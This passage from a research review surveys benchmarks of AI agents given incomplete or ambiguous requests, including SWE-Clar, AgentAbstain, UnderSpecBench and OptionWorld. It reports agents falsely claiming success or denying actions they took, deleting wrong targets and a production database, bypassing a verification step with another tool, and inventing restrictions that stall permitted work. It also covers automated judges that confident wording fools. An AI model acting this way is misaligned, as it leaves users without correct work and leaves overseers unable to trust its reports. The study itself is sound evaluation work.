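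Deleting a requirement sometimes leaves a complete request for a different task. For example, deleting the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "Find me all users", and an agent that lists every user has fulfilled the new request. Pu and colleagues discarded a variant as a *new task* if every run reached the same unsuccessful result and a language model judged that the agents had carried out the request as written. Of the 233 variants they made from office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The meeting task in AM-Bench might well have been classified as a new task.

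This filter makes the test fairer, but it also removes some of the cases that matter most here. If a user wants a list of people aged 18 to 34 but forgets to mention the age range, the agent can't tell from the request that anything is missing, and the user will receive a list that looks complete but is useless. Keeping such cases in a test is reasonable if the aim is to measure how often users receive wrong results, but they can't show that an agent reasoned badly.

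In the LHAW set built from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 original tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 47 of the 100 altered ones. A score near 50 percent is unsurprising because Pu and colleagues chose the altered tasks so that half were outcome-critical. The breakdown by type of missing information is more useful. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.7 percent of variants missing a constraint, such as a threshold or a time limit, and 91.7 percent of those missing background knowledge, though judging by the scores there were only about a dozen of the latter.

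Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording could be harder for an agent than a deletion. A phrase such as "the file" often led to a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the reference could make the gap noticeable. In AM-Bench, by contrast, missing information reduced success more than ambiguity did for goals, context and constraints. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because LHAW replaces a phrase with a vaguer one, whereas AM-Bench's ambiguous versions often keep part of the original instruction. The LHAW comparison also used only one model, Gemini 3 Flash.

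LHAW doesn't score compliance separately. A run that ends with a wrong list and a run that stops halfway can both count as failures, so its success rates don't show how many failures the user would notice. In some runs, its agents could also question a simulated user. The next section covers tests of that kind.

### Constraints an agent can discover

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter checked more directly that agents had a fair chance. For *Implicit Intelligence*, they wrote 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone, and two independent experts had to agree that an agent could discover each hidden requirement without tricks and that users in general would expect it. Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone, reporting the result of each action according to a written description. The agents could take up to 50 steps but couldn't ask the user anything.

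The scenarios fall into four categories. The table shows the percentage in which each of two models met every requirement.

| Category | Example of a hidden requirement | Scenarios | GPT-5.2-pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | Let emergency contacts through when silencing the phone at a medical appointment | 70 | 51.4 | 30.0 |
| Catastrophic risk | Check that files have a backup before deleting them | 56 | 48.2 | 50.0 |
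| Privacy and security | Remove internal comments before forwarding a thread | 46 | 47.8 | 41.3 |
| Accessibility | Enlarge the text on a video call for a user with poor eyesight | 33 | 42.4 | 39.4 |
| All | | 205 | 48.3 | 39.5 |

GPT-5.2-pro scored highest overall among the 16 models. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9 percent of scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5 percent and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7 percent. Longer reasoning barely helped, adding 1.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.5.

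Many failures occurred because agents acted without checking relevant information. In one scenario, the user wants captions for a lecture whose sound is playing through an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Most agents turned on captions on the phone instead. They could have avoided this mistake with a single call to check where the sound was playing, but agents skipped this check in 73 percent of such scenarios. Similarly, 68 percent of agents archived old documents without checking whether any were awaiting legal review.

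Other agents found the right feature but changed only one of the two settings it needed. In this task, two colleagues want to listen to a podcast with one AirPod each. The agent has to turn on mono sound so that both earbuds play everything, and center the balance, which the user has set far to the right. Across 11 models, 89 percent turned on mono sound and only 11 percent also centered the balance. Without the second change, the agent can report that both earbuds carry the full sound, but one colleague can barely hear it.

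These examples are closer to false completeness in ordinary use than AM-Bench's forbidden packets, because the agents could have found what they needed. But the scores don't estimate how often false completeness happens. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter made scenarios harder until a model failed, then kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. They also had no fully specified versions for comparison, so we can't tell how many agents would have centered the balance if the user had asked, although it's hard to see why they wouldn't.

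Some of the expectations are debatable too. One user asks for less motion on the screen while editing a video, and the calendar shows that the session ends in two hours. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter count leaving the setting on afterward as a failure. Some users would be glad to have the setting restored, but others would be puzzled when the phone changed it by itself. A test that also included users who wanted the change to last could show whether an agent can distinguish them from users who wanted it only for the session.

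### Guessing which object the user means

When a request matches several objects, an agent has clearer reason to suspect that something is missing. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 families of DevOps tasks, which involve releasing and running software. The tasks include deleting old code branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behavior of a tool.

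Each family has 32 wordings of the same request, making 2,208 in all. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they name the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system (two levels). A vague wording might call the target only "the old one". The environment and the correct action stay the same across the wordings in a family.

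A program compares the environment before and after the run. It records a *wrong-target* action if the agent changed something other than the intended object, for example by deleting a colleague's branch instead of the user's. It records an *over-scope* action if the agent did more than the task needed or allowed, for example by clearing a whole cache when the user wanted one folder removed. A single run can contain both.

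Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness, with all permission requests turned off. Depending on the combination, 27.0 to 46.3 percent of runs crossed at least one of these boundaries. The abstract reports a higher range, 55.8 to 67.8 percent, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek V4 in the OpenCode harness acted most often, in 83.0 percent of runs. Across all runs, it had the highest rates of both safe success (36.8 percent) and crossed boundaries (46.3 percent).

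How precisely the request identified the target mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more (safe success) fell from 67.9 percent when the request named a unique target to 8.6 percent when the target was vaguest. Wrong-target actions rose from 9.6 to 75.1 percent. An agent can often work out what to do with an object once it knows which one the user means, and vagueness about the action did less harm, reducing safe success from 50.9 to 29.4 percent.

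The decision rule described earlier also implies that agents should act less readily when a wrong guess would do more damage. But they acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or production system (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). The comparison used only two levels of wording, so a stronger warning might have had more effect. Still, the result is worrying because the real incidents behind these tasks were damaging. Ji and colleagues describe one from 2026 in which an agent reportedly working on a company's test environment deleted the company's production database and backups.

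Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, which suggests that they noticed the gap at least some of the time. How often they asked varied with the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3 percent of runs in OpenCode and 44.5 percent in Claude Code, while DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7 percent. The small model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5 percent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking a more obvious option.

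A wrong-target action in this test is better evidence of unjustified guessing than a violation in AM-Bench's meeting task is, because the agent could see that several objects fit the description. It doesn't establish false completeness, though, because Ji and colleagues classified an agent's closing message only if the agent hadn't acted. The scores therefore don't show how many agents admitted that they had guessed. If an agent deletes the wrong branch but reports "I assumed you meant the March branch", the user can start repairing the damage. Most of the models were also small, and stronger agents may guess less.

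### Missing facts and invented restrictions

Agents can also over-apply constraints, as models did in the choice experiments. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents acting as personal assistants over 60 simulated days both did this and missed information. The test has eight simulated lives, each with 24 matters that need attention, such as an insurer claiming that a premium is unpaid when the bank has a receipt for it. The assistant has broad responsibilities and must notice these matters itself. It can read records, contact people and ask for approval.

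Six systems ran three times in each of the eight lives. They resolved between 23.6 percent (Grok 4.6) and 61.6 percent (GPT-6 Astra) of the matters, though Astra ran in a different harness from the rest. In nearly half of the 2,096 failures, the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline.

Zhang and colleagues set aside 160 failures caused by the simulation's normal limits and looked for the main problem in each of the other 1,936. In 30.2 percent, the agent hadn't obtained the necessary information or hadn't put it together. In 21.3 percent, it didn't take an available action or didn't adjust one that wasn't working. In 18.9 percent, it imposed a restriction on itself that wasn't in the task. They couldn't diagnose another 21.3 percent from the records, so all of these shares are uncertain.

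In one case, the model Qwen restricted itself by saving a guess as a rule, which made a temporary setback permanent. It asked for a rent review on Day 19, and the office rejected the request because the evidence didn't match the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing and saved a note telling itself to try again once that record appeared. On Day 24, it reported that it was still waiting, although the office had never asked for another record.

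Self-imposed restrictions accounted for 29.8 percent of Qwen's classified failures and 2.4 percent of Astra's. Of Claude Fable 5.1's failures, 46.3 percent involved missing information and 23.4 percent involved self-imposed restrictions. A general instruction to be more cautious, or to be bolder, could therefore fix one kind of failure and worsen the other.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave the model Qwen3-Max a false note forbidding it to contact someone. The model then made an allowed inquiry in only 5 of 60 trials. Rewording the note without changing its meaning raised the count to 8, and correcting the note to permit questions but not commitments raised it to 60. In 360 control trials with a real ban on contact, the agent never broke the ban. This is strong evidence that a false restriction in an agent's notes can stop it from asking, and that correcting the note can get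 it to ask again without making it reckless. But the researchers supplied the false note themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how to stop agents from inventing one.

When an assistant invents a restriction, a user who checks can usually see that work was left undone. But the user may not check if they assume the assistant is handling the matter.

### False success and automated judges

All of these tests need a way to judge whether a run succeeded. Reading transcripts is slow, so developers often have a language model judge them. Advani examined how well such models detect false success, in which an agent claims to have done something it hasn't. The study used 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The benchmark compares the company's records at the end of a run with those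 a correct run would produce.

Of these runs, 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures (36 percent), the agent claimed success in its last message. In 753 it either handed the customer to a person or admitted that it hadn't finished, and the other 361 were unclear. False claims of success made up 45 percent of failures for the airline and 47 percent for the shop, but only 3 percent for the telecom company, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the device or account. Advani suggests that independent checking may have discouraged false claims, but only the telecom setting allowed it, and that setting also differed from the others in other ways.

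These labels don't match this report's definition exactly. Advani sorted the failed runs by phrases in the last message, such as "has been processed". An agent that moved a customer to the wrong flight and truthfully reported the change could therefore count as a false success. Human reviewers agreed with the label in 92 of 100 of these cases, so such mistakes may be uncommon, but a few of the 616 could be cases of false completeness.

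Advani then asked five language models to tell false successes from real ones, using several prompts. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when it read the run without the agent's last message. It scored 0.63 when given the complete task specification, which the agent had never seen.

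The judges seem to have trusted confident language. They rated runs that ended with a claim of success as considerably more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. When they compared false successes with honest failures, they did much worse than chance because they found the honest agents more suspicious. Training agents to please such a judge would risk teaching them to sound confident.

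A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. If a company could review only 10 percent of runs, it would find 72 percent of the false successes using the classifier and 13 percent using the best judge. But half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms, and its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when the researcher trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse. The classifier learns how false claims tend to be worded in one kind of conversation, without checking whether they are false.

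Judges can do better when the fault is concrete. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its judge could generally spot agents that claimed success without completing the task. In one case, an agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, and the judge detected that it wasn't. Checking an action against a specific criterion, as the judge did here, is easier than deciding whether a long conversation went well. The paper gives only a general impression of its judge's performance, whereas Advani measured the error rate.

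A judge's accuracy also depends on the information it is given. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only the goal and the final answer had a false-alarm rate of 33 percent, even though its prompt stated that being unable to verify something is not evidence of a fault. Such a judge also cannot directly see a skipped step, such as an eligibility check that the agent omitted before issuing a refund.

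Checking the records directly, as with the missing airline refund, detects false success more reliably than any of these judges. False completeness can pass the same check, since the mail server's records would show that the agent forwarded the thread. The evaluator has to know the hidden constraint to find the fault, and may also need to see more than the final state. The 12 identical access-log reports showed that an agent can read a secret file and still write the same correct report as one that never opened it, so AM-Bench checks compliance against the log of actions. A correct final state can also hide a skipped procedure. Advani cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), who found procedural violations in 27 to 78 percent of the runs that a similar benchmark had counted as successes.

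AM-Bench's evaluator could check for the missing rule because the designers had written it down before deleting it. A company that monitors real requests usually has only the request. It can add rules that hold for most of its users, such as one against sending internal prices to outsiders, and check every run against them. That would catch the forwarded thread, but not a breach of a condition that only one user knew about.

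## Tests of asking and abstaining

When only the user knows a constraint, the assistant has to ask about it, or decline to act and explain why. In most of the agent tests described so far, nobody answered the agents' questions. Other tests give the agent a simulated user to question, or include tasks that it shouldn't carry out as given.

Getting a good result by asking takes four skills: noticing the gap, choosing the question, understanding the reply and using it. In the email example, the assistant has to notice that the vendor may not be entitled to see some of the comments, then ask a question that reminds the user of them. Suppose the user replies, "Leave out anything about money except the deposit." The assistant has to understand that the deposit stays in, then remove the right messages. If it got each step right 90 percent of the time, it would complete the task correctly only about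 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). The final email wouldn't show which step had failed.

### Scoring understanding and software separately

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these skills separately. It turned 100 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000, into test tasks. The agent plays the freelancer and starts with an incomplete request and a folder of files. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, plays the client and has the complete requirements. A supervisor model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it. The agent can ask any number of questions, but once it stops asking, it can't consult the client again.

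The researchers then save everything the agent has learned and start two separate runs from that point. In one, the agent writes the software and passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. There are 512 of these questions, about five per task. A correct answer earns one point and a partly correct one half a point.

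The runs have to be separate because the questions could reveal requirements the agent had missed. An agent that had overlooked refunds would learn from a question about them that they mattered, and could then add them to the software.

The table gives the results for nine models as percentages.

| Model | Understanding | Requirements met by the software | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5 | 88.5 | 67.0 |
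| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 63.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1 | 84.4 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 81.3 | 85.9 | 55.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 76.8 | 82.4 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9 | 82.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.8 | 82.7 | 49.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.2 | 77.8 | 39.0 |

GPT-6 Astra did best on all three measures. It scored 87.5 percent for understanding and 67.0 percent for tasks, where a single unmet requirement fails the whole task. Its software met 88.5 percent of the individual requirements, which is close to its score for understanding, so the lower task score does not show that Astra failed to turn its understanding into code. Astra also helped to write the questions, the acceptance tests and the reference solutions. This may have given it an advantage, although two human reviewers checked the tasks for consistency.

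Across nine models, those that understood more also passed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.89. This is weak evidence that understanding leads to better software, because the sample is small and a stronger model may simply be better at both. Individual requirements showed the same pattern. When an agent had explained a requirement correctly, its software met that requirement in 86.3 to 91.3 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 33.9 to 68.4 percent when its explanation was wrong. This difference may arise partly because some requirements are hard both to explain and to build.

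Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed how much information two of the models received.

| Model | Information available | Understanding | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Request and files only | 41.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Client's answers as well | 71.8 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Complete requirements | 93.1 | 75.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Request and files only | 35.1 | 5.0 |
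| GLM-5.3 Flash | Client's answers as well | 73.2 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Complete requirements | 96.2 | 71.0 |

Both models did much better when they asked the client questions. Without asking, they could still work out over a third of what the client wanted, but that was hardly ever enough to pass a task. Luna failed 51 tasks after questioning the client and 25 when given the complete requirements, so roughly half of its failures after asking came from missing information and half from difficulty building the software.

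### Where requirements get lost

The agents had never obtained most of the missing information. They stopped asking, although nothing forced them to, when the client had fully disclosed only 33.6 to 53.7 percent of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. Human analysts showed the same tendency in the studies by Pitts and Browne. The agents worked out some of the remaining requirements from the files or from general knowledge, which is one reason their understanding scores are higher than these percentages.

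The agents lost much less from misunderstanding the client's replies. Once the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the agents answered questions about it incorrectly in 2.8 to 6.4 percent of cases and incompletely in another 2.4 to 14.9 percent.

Agents also failed to use some of the information correctly. For 6.1 to 7.8 percent of all requirements, an agent explained the requirement correctly but its software failed the test. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that the program should report an error if the historical data were malformed, but return empty results if the data were valid and empty. Its code converted the input to a list before checking it, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list. The program therefore returned empty results instead of an error. A client who had heard Luna's explanation would have had no reason to suspect the mistake.

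The timing of the questions mattered too. When Li, Wang and colleagues let the same two models keep asking questions while writing the code, Luna's pass rate fell from 49 percent of the tasks to 26 percent, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39 percent to 13 percent. Their scores for understanding also fell. The researchers suspect that the agents confused abandoned assumptions with the client's current requirements. Stronger models may cope better, but the result is a reason to ask about important constraints before starting work that depends on them.

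### Choosing what to ask about

In SWE-Clar, an agent that doesn't know which requirements it is missing can't find out by asking the client for all of them. The client responds by asking which part of the project the agent wants to discuss, so the agent has to think of the subject itself.

It had some help, because its instructions listed several things to check, including what the software should accept and produce. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 101 website projects and gave them less guidance. The user's opening request leaves out an average of about six requirements, which concern how people interact with the site, what it contains or how it looks. The model can ask up to 20 questions, one at a time.

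The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32 percent of the hidden requirements, and Claude Opus 4.5 uncovered 8 percent. No model uncovered more than about 1 percent of the requirements for visual style. Asking more questions didn't necessarily help. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 questions in almost every interview but uncovered only 13 percent of the requirements.

Reasoning before each question raised the share of DeepSeek's exploratory questions that uncovered something from 47 to 62 percent. But DeepSeek also stopped after about six turns instead of 11, and the share of requirements it uncovered fell from 32 to 19 percent.

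These figures don't measure false completeness, because a missed style preference is often easy to correct. But if a company's brand rules forbid the colors on the finished site, the company can't use the site. The near-zero score is worrying mainly because the models had many chances to ask about appearance and almost never did.

*From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces OntoAgent, a system from the same group that gives the model a tree of topics. The tree has interaction, content and style at the top, then functions such as search, then details such as how to sort the results. A language model filled in the lower levels by reading descriptions of other website projects. During an interview, OntoAgent starts with the topics most relevant to the user's request, changes the order as replies come in, and drops topics that the user has ruled out.

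With GPT-5.1 as the interviewer, the system uncovered 69 percent of the hidden requirements, compared with 13 percent for the model on its own. For style requirements, the share rose from under 1 percent to 55 percent. The list alone raised the total from 13 to 41 percent, half of the overall improvement, and the rest came from choosing the order and dropping topics. Six other models uncovered between 55 and 68 percent when they used the system.

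This agrees with research on human analysts, in which students with a structured interview did better than practitioners without one. In both cases, the benefit depends on how well the designers know which subjects matter. OntoAgent's list closely matched the test because its three top-level topics are the three categories that ReqElicitGym uses to classify its hidden requirements, and its details came from the same collection of website projects, although not from the projects in the test.

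A good prompt achieved much of the improvement without a list. Before each question, one earlier method shows the model a common interviewing mistake to avoid. It uncovered 52 percent of all requirements but only 17 percent of style requirements, so OntoAgent's main advantage was in style, which models neglect.

In a small trial with six people playing clients, participants rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7 and the next best method's at 5.11. The ratings don't measure how many requirements each method missed. Each interview took about 20 minutes, which is too long for a small task, so for small tasks an assistant would have to use such a list mainly to check its own draft.

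### Whether agents ask without being told

The agents in SWE-Clar and ReqElicitGym had instructions to question the client, so their results don't show whether they would have asked without them. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked at this directly. It used GPT-4o to write a shorter, vaguer version of each of 500 real reports of software problems. Coding agents then tried to fix the problems under three conditions: with the full report, with the vague report alone, or with the vague report and a simulated user who had the full one.

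Without instructions to ask questions, the agents started work immediately, even when the report left out a great deal. The researchers had to make asking compulsory to measure its benefits. Asking increased the number of problems solved by up to 74 percent compared with the vague report alone. After asking, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many problems as it did with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B solved 54 percent as many.

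When the researchers encouraged the agents to ask but left the decision to them, most couldn't tell the vague reports from the complete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 (89 percent accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84 percent) did this well. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the newer agents that Huang and colleagues tested in AM-Bench also rarely asked about missing constraints.

Some agents asked a question and then ignored the answer. Records of Qwen 3 Coder's work show that it sometimes asked which files needed changing, received the answer, and then searched the code for the same information. It solved 52.4 percent of the problems for which it had obtained file locations and 55.4 percent of the others. We can't conclude that the answers made it worse, because it may have asked about harder problems.

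*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 coding agents on 750 programming problems with information removed or blurred. It instructed every agent to ask when something was unclear and not to guess, so its results can't show whether agents ask unprompted. Under these instructions, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95.1 percent of the missing technical details, and CodeLlama-70B recovered 38.5 percent. These results don't contradict *Ambig-SWE*, because an agent may be good at asking when told to and still not ask on its own.

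ClarEval also measures how much of the user's time an agent takes. GPT-5-Coder often put several questions into one message and resolved a missing detail after 1.5 turns on average. Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4 turns. It would ask about the type of data, wait for the answer, and only then ask about the sort order. Fewer turns are usually better for the user, although a long list of questions in one message also takes effort to answer.

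Every problem in ClarEval has something missing, so an agent could ask about everything without lowering its score. As with the paired questions in the choice experiments, a fairer test would also include complete requests and count unnecessary questions against the agent. Complete requests matter even more when developers train models to ask more often, because a model could learn to raise its score by asking every time.

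Complete requests are a useful comparison only if they look similar to the incomplete ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that reports people had naturally left incomplete contained more code, error messages and file references than the vague ones GPT-4o wrote. An agent could learn to treat short reports without such details as incomplete, and then fail to notice when a long, detailed report lacks the decisive fact.

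The wording of a request can also make a gap too obvious. One ClarEval example changes a request to add up the even numbers in a list into a request for a function to "process" the list, which nobody could write without asking what it should do. Another example is closer to false completeness. The original problem asks for the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string, and the altered version asks only for a palindrome that uses the string. An agent could write a working function for the altered request, and the user might not notice the fault until the function returned a longer palindrome than necessary.

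In other cases, a question may not be necessary. In a third example, "organize" replaces "sort" in an instruction to order a list by its "id" field. Li, Wu and Chang praise GPT-5-Coder for asking whether the order should be ascending or descending, and count CodeLlama's choice of ascending order as a failure. But the original instruction didn't specify a direction either, and many programmers would rightly have sorted the list in ascending order without asking.

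### When the agent should not proceed

Sometimes an agent should abstain from a task even if it can complete it. *AgentAbstain* tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one thing to turn a task the agent should carry out into one it shouldn't. For example, a user asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 version of some proposed legislation. In the task where the agent should abstain, the file's own records give its date as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025.

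To pass that version, the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification without taking any action the researchers classed as critical. It passes the pair only if it also does the job when nothing is wrong. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 percent.

The researchers tested 17 models. The table shows, as percentages, the two kinds of error for three of them and the average for all 17.

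| Model | Failed when it should act | Failed when it should abstain | Passed both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5 | 34.6 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.5 | 21.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3 | 56.4 | 39.7 |
| Average of 17 models | 19.4 | 40.9 | 45.7 |

Failures on the tasks that the agent should carry out include both *false abstention*, where it declines to act, and attempts that went wrong, so the figures in that column are upper limits on false abstention. The top two models have almost the same overall score but make very different errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro would be the better choice where unnecessary refusals do more harm than wrong actions, and Claude Opus 4.7 would be better where wrong actions do more harm.

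The failures to abstain also differ in how they affect the user. In 19.7 percent of all runs in which the agent should have abstained, it carried on without any warning, which is the outcome closest to false completeness. In another 17.8 percent, it didn't take the action but also didn't explain that it was holding back, so the user wasn't clearly told what to fix. In 2.6 percent, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't, the reverse of false success. A user who believed that claim would not know there was damage to repair.

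The agents did best when they lacked a tool they needed, passing both versions of 67 percent of those pairs. They did worst when the evidence conflicted, passing both versions of 28 percent, possibly because an agent can choose one source and still produce a complete report, whereas it can't easily finish the job without the right tool. Similarly, agents in AM-Bench usually stopped when the goal was missing, but not when a constraint was missing.

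Liu and colleagues give an agent the same credit for refusing as for asking a useful question, and the agent never receives an answer. An agent could therefore score well by refusing tasks it could have finished after a single reply. They also don't count an agent as abstaining if it takes a critical action while expressing doubts. This rule is sensible for deleting files or sending money, but it is too strict when the user can easily undo the action and the agent has clearly stated its assumption.

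In-car assistants face a similar choice between acting, checking and asking. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests them with a simulated driver and 58 tools for functions such as navigation and charging. In the ambiguous tasks, according to *TRACE* (2026), the agent should resolve the ambiguity itself where it can and ask the driver only when it has to. An agent that always asked would do badly. In other tasks, the researchers remove a tool or a piece of information, and the agent has to admit that it can't do what the driver wants.

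Even the leading reasoning models passed fewer than half of the ambiguous tasks consistently, because they acted too soon. When information or tools were missing, they often invented something to satisfy the request. *Policy as Code* (2026) explains that the main measure counts a task only if the agent passes it in all three attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an agent that passed 79 percent of attempts would pass about 49 percent of tasks by this measure. A score below half can therefore come from an agent that usually behaves well. Drivers would still notice the failures, because they use the same functions every day.

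### Does reasoning help a model to abstain?

The evidence doesn't clearly show that longer reasoning makes a model more likely to abstain when it should. AbstentionBench (2025) contains about 35,000 questions that have no proper answer, and Liu and colleagues report that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem on this benchmark.

Their own results for newer models are mixed. They calculated how often each model abstained correctly, counting only the pairs in which it also completed the task it should have completed, so that the score would depend less on general ability. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 40.9 percent, and GPT-5, which does, scored 66.5 percent. The four later models in the GPT-5 series scored lower than GPT-5, between 53.2 and 64.0 percent. Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining from one generation to the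 next, while DeepSeek's models became better at completing tasks and worse at abstaining.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, data and other training. But they make it unlikely that reasoning training always harms abstention, or that it is enough to fix poor abstention. The behavior a developer rewards during training may matter more than how long the model thinks.

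### Naming a restriction and proceeding

Some of the failures in AgentAbstain occurred after the agent had noticed the problem. In one case, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't use a required verification step, so it bypassed the step with a different tool. Liu and colleagues call this *half-acknowledgment*, in which the model mentions a constraint and then proceeds as if mentioning it were enough.

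Answering with a warning is different from guessing silently because the user may see the warning. In the embargo case, a careful user could read the label in the response and decide not to pass the content on. But if the agent had sent the document to someone else, the warning would have come too late.

In the tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had shown it to the agent. This figure alone doesn't prove that the agents understood the reason, since a model can overlook a line in a long output. The cases of half-acknowledgment are stronger evidence that they did, because the agents stated the restriction themselves.

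Other agents reported the problem only after they had acted. When asked to cancel a flight and book another, seven models canceled the original booking before pointing out that the instructions for the new one contradicted each other. They could have avoided this by checking those instructions first.

High stakes didn't make the agents much more careful. They abstained correctly in 58.5 percent of the tasks that involved changing something and 61.8 percent of those that only required a report. Whether a mistake would affect a shared system had similarly made little difference to the DevOps agents in UnderSpecBench. In AgentAbstain, three models attempted a $5 million transfer that they should have declined, and it failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money.

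Making the model better at detecting gaps would not be enough to prevent failures like these. A harness could help by blocking an irreversible action until a required check has succeeded, but only if somebody has specified that check in advance.

### How far to trust a simulated user

The measured benefits of asking depend on who answers. A common objection is that simulated users answer more fully than people do, and this is probably true in SWE-Clar, because the simulated client has every requirement in writing and the supervisor sends back any reply that leaves out something the question called for. A real client may be busy, have forgotten the requirement or never have put it into words. GPT-5.6 Luna's gain from 6 to 49 percent of tasks is therefore best read as what asking can achieve with a knowledgeable and patient client.

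However, Jin and colleagues' simulated user appeared slightly less forthcoming than people. They compared it with people in 33 recorded interviews about software for a hair salon and a chain of ski resorts. They replayed the interviewer's side of each conversation and checked whether the simulated user revealed a requirement at the same points as the person had. Its rate of revealing something the person had kept back was 8 percent, and its rate of keeping back something the person had revealed was 13 percent.

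The comparison is only partly reassuring. The people in interviews like these usually play a role, so they are less likely than a real customer to have years of habits that they no longer notice. No simulated user in these tests resembles the ship surveyor who relied on a "gut feeling" that he thought was impossible to describe. The questions also came from old recordings, so the comparison can't show how a person would react to an AI interviewer or when they would lose patience with it.

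Simulated users also make mistakes. In SWE-Clar, the supervisor sent back 561 of the client's 4,418 replies for revision, and about half of those drafts were wrong. Most became correct after revision. Without the supervisor, some agents that asked good questions would have received false answers and been blamed for the result.

ClarEval's simulated user works from a script that matches keywords in the agent's question. If nothing matches, it replies that it has no specific requirements and that the agent should follow standard practice. In a check of 200 of the agents' messages, the script failed to recognize 5 of the 89 valid questions, so the agent asked about a real requirement and was told there wasn't one. Real users also wrongly answer "no" to a question about special requirements when they have forgotten what is in the thread.

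The simulated user in Ambig-SWE answers "I don't have that information" when the original report doesn't contain the answer to the agent's question. This is safer than a false "no", because the agent can then treat the question as open and state its assumption when it delivers the work.

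## Training experiments on answering versus asking

Several agents in these tests asked good questions when told to but hardly any otherwise. One proposed explanation is preference training, in which annotators usually read a conversation up to some point and choose the better next message. A full answer looks useful immediately, but a question helps only after the user has replied and the model has used the reply, and annotators choose before that happens. In the email example, an annotator would have to imagine the vendor reading the company's maximum price to see why asking about it is better than replying "Done".

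*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) offers this explanation as speculation. It resembles the argument that benchmarks reward guessing, but here the fault lies in how much of the later conversation the labels take into account, so researchers can test the explanation by changing the labels.

### Before and after preference training

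In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared models with people in recorded conversations. They counted three kinds of remark that help people check they understand each other: clarifying questions, follow-up questions that ask for more detail, and acknowledgments such as "I see". Given the same conversation so far, a model's next message was on average 77.5 percent less likely than a person's to contain one.

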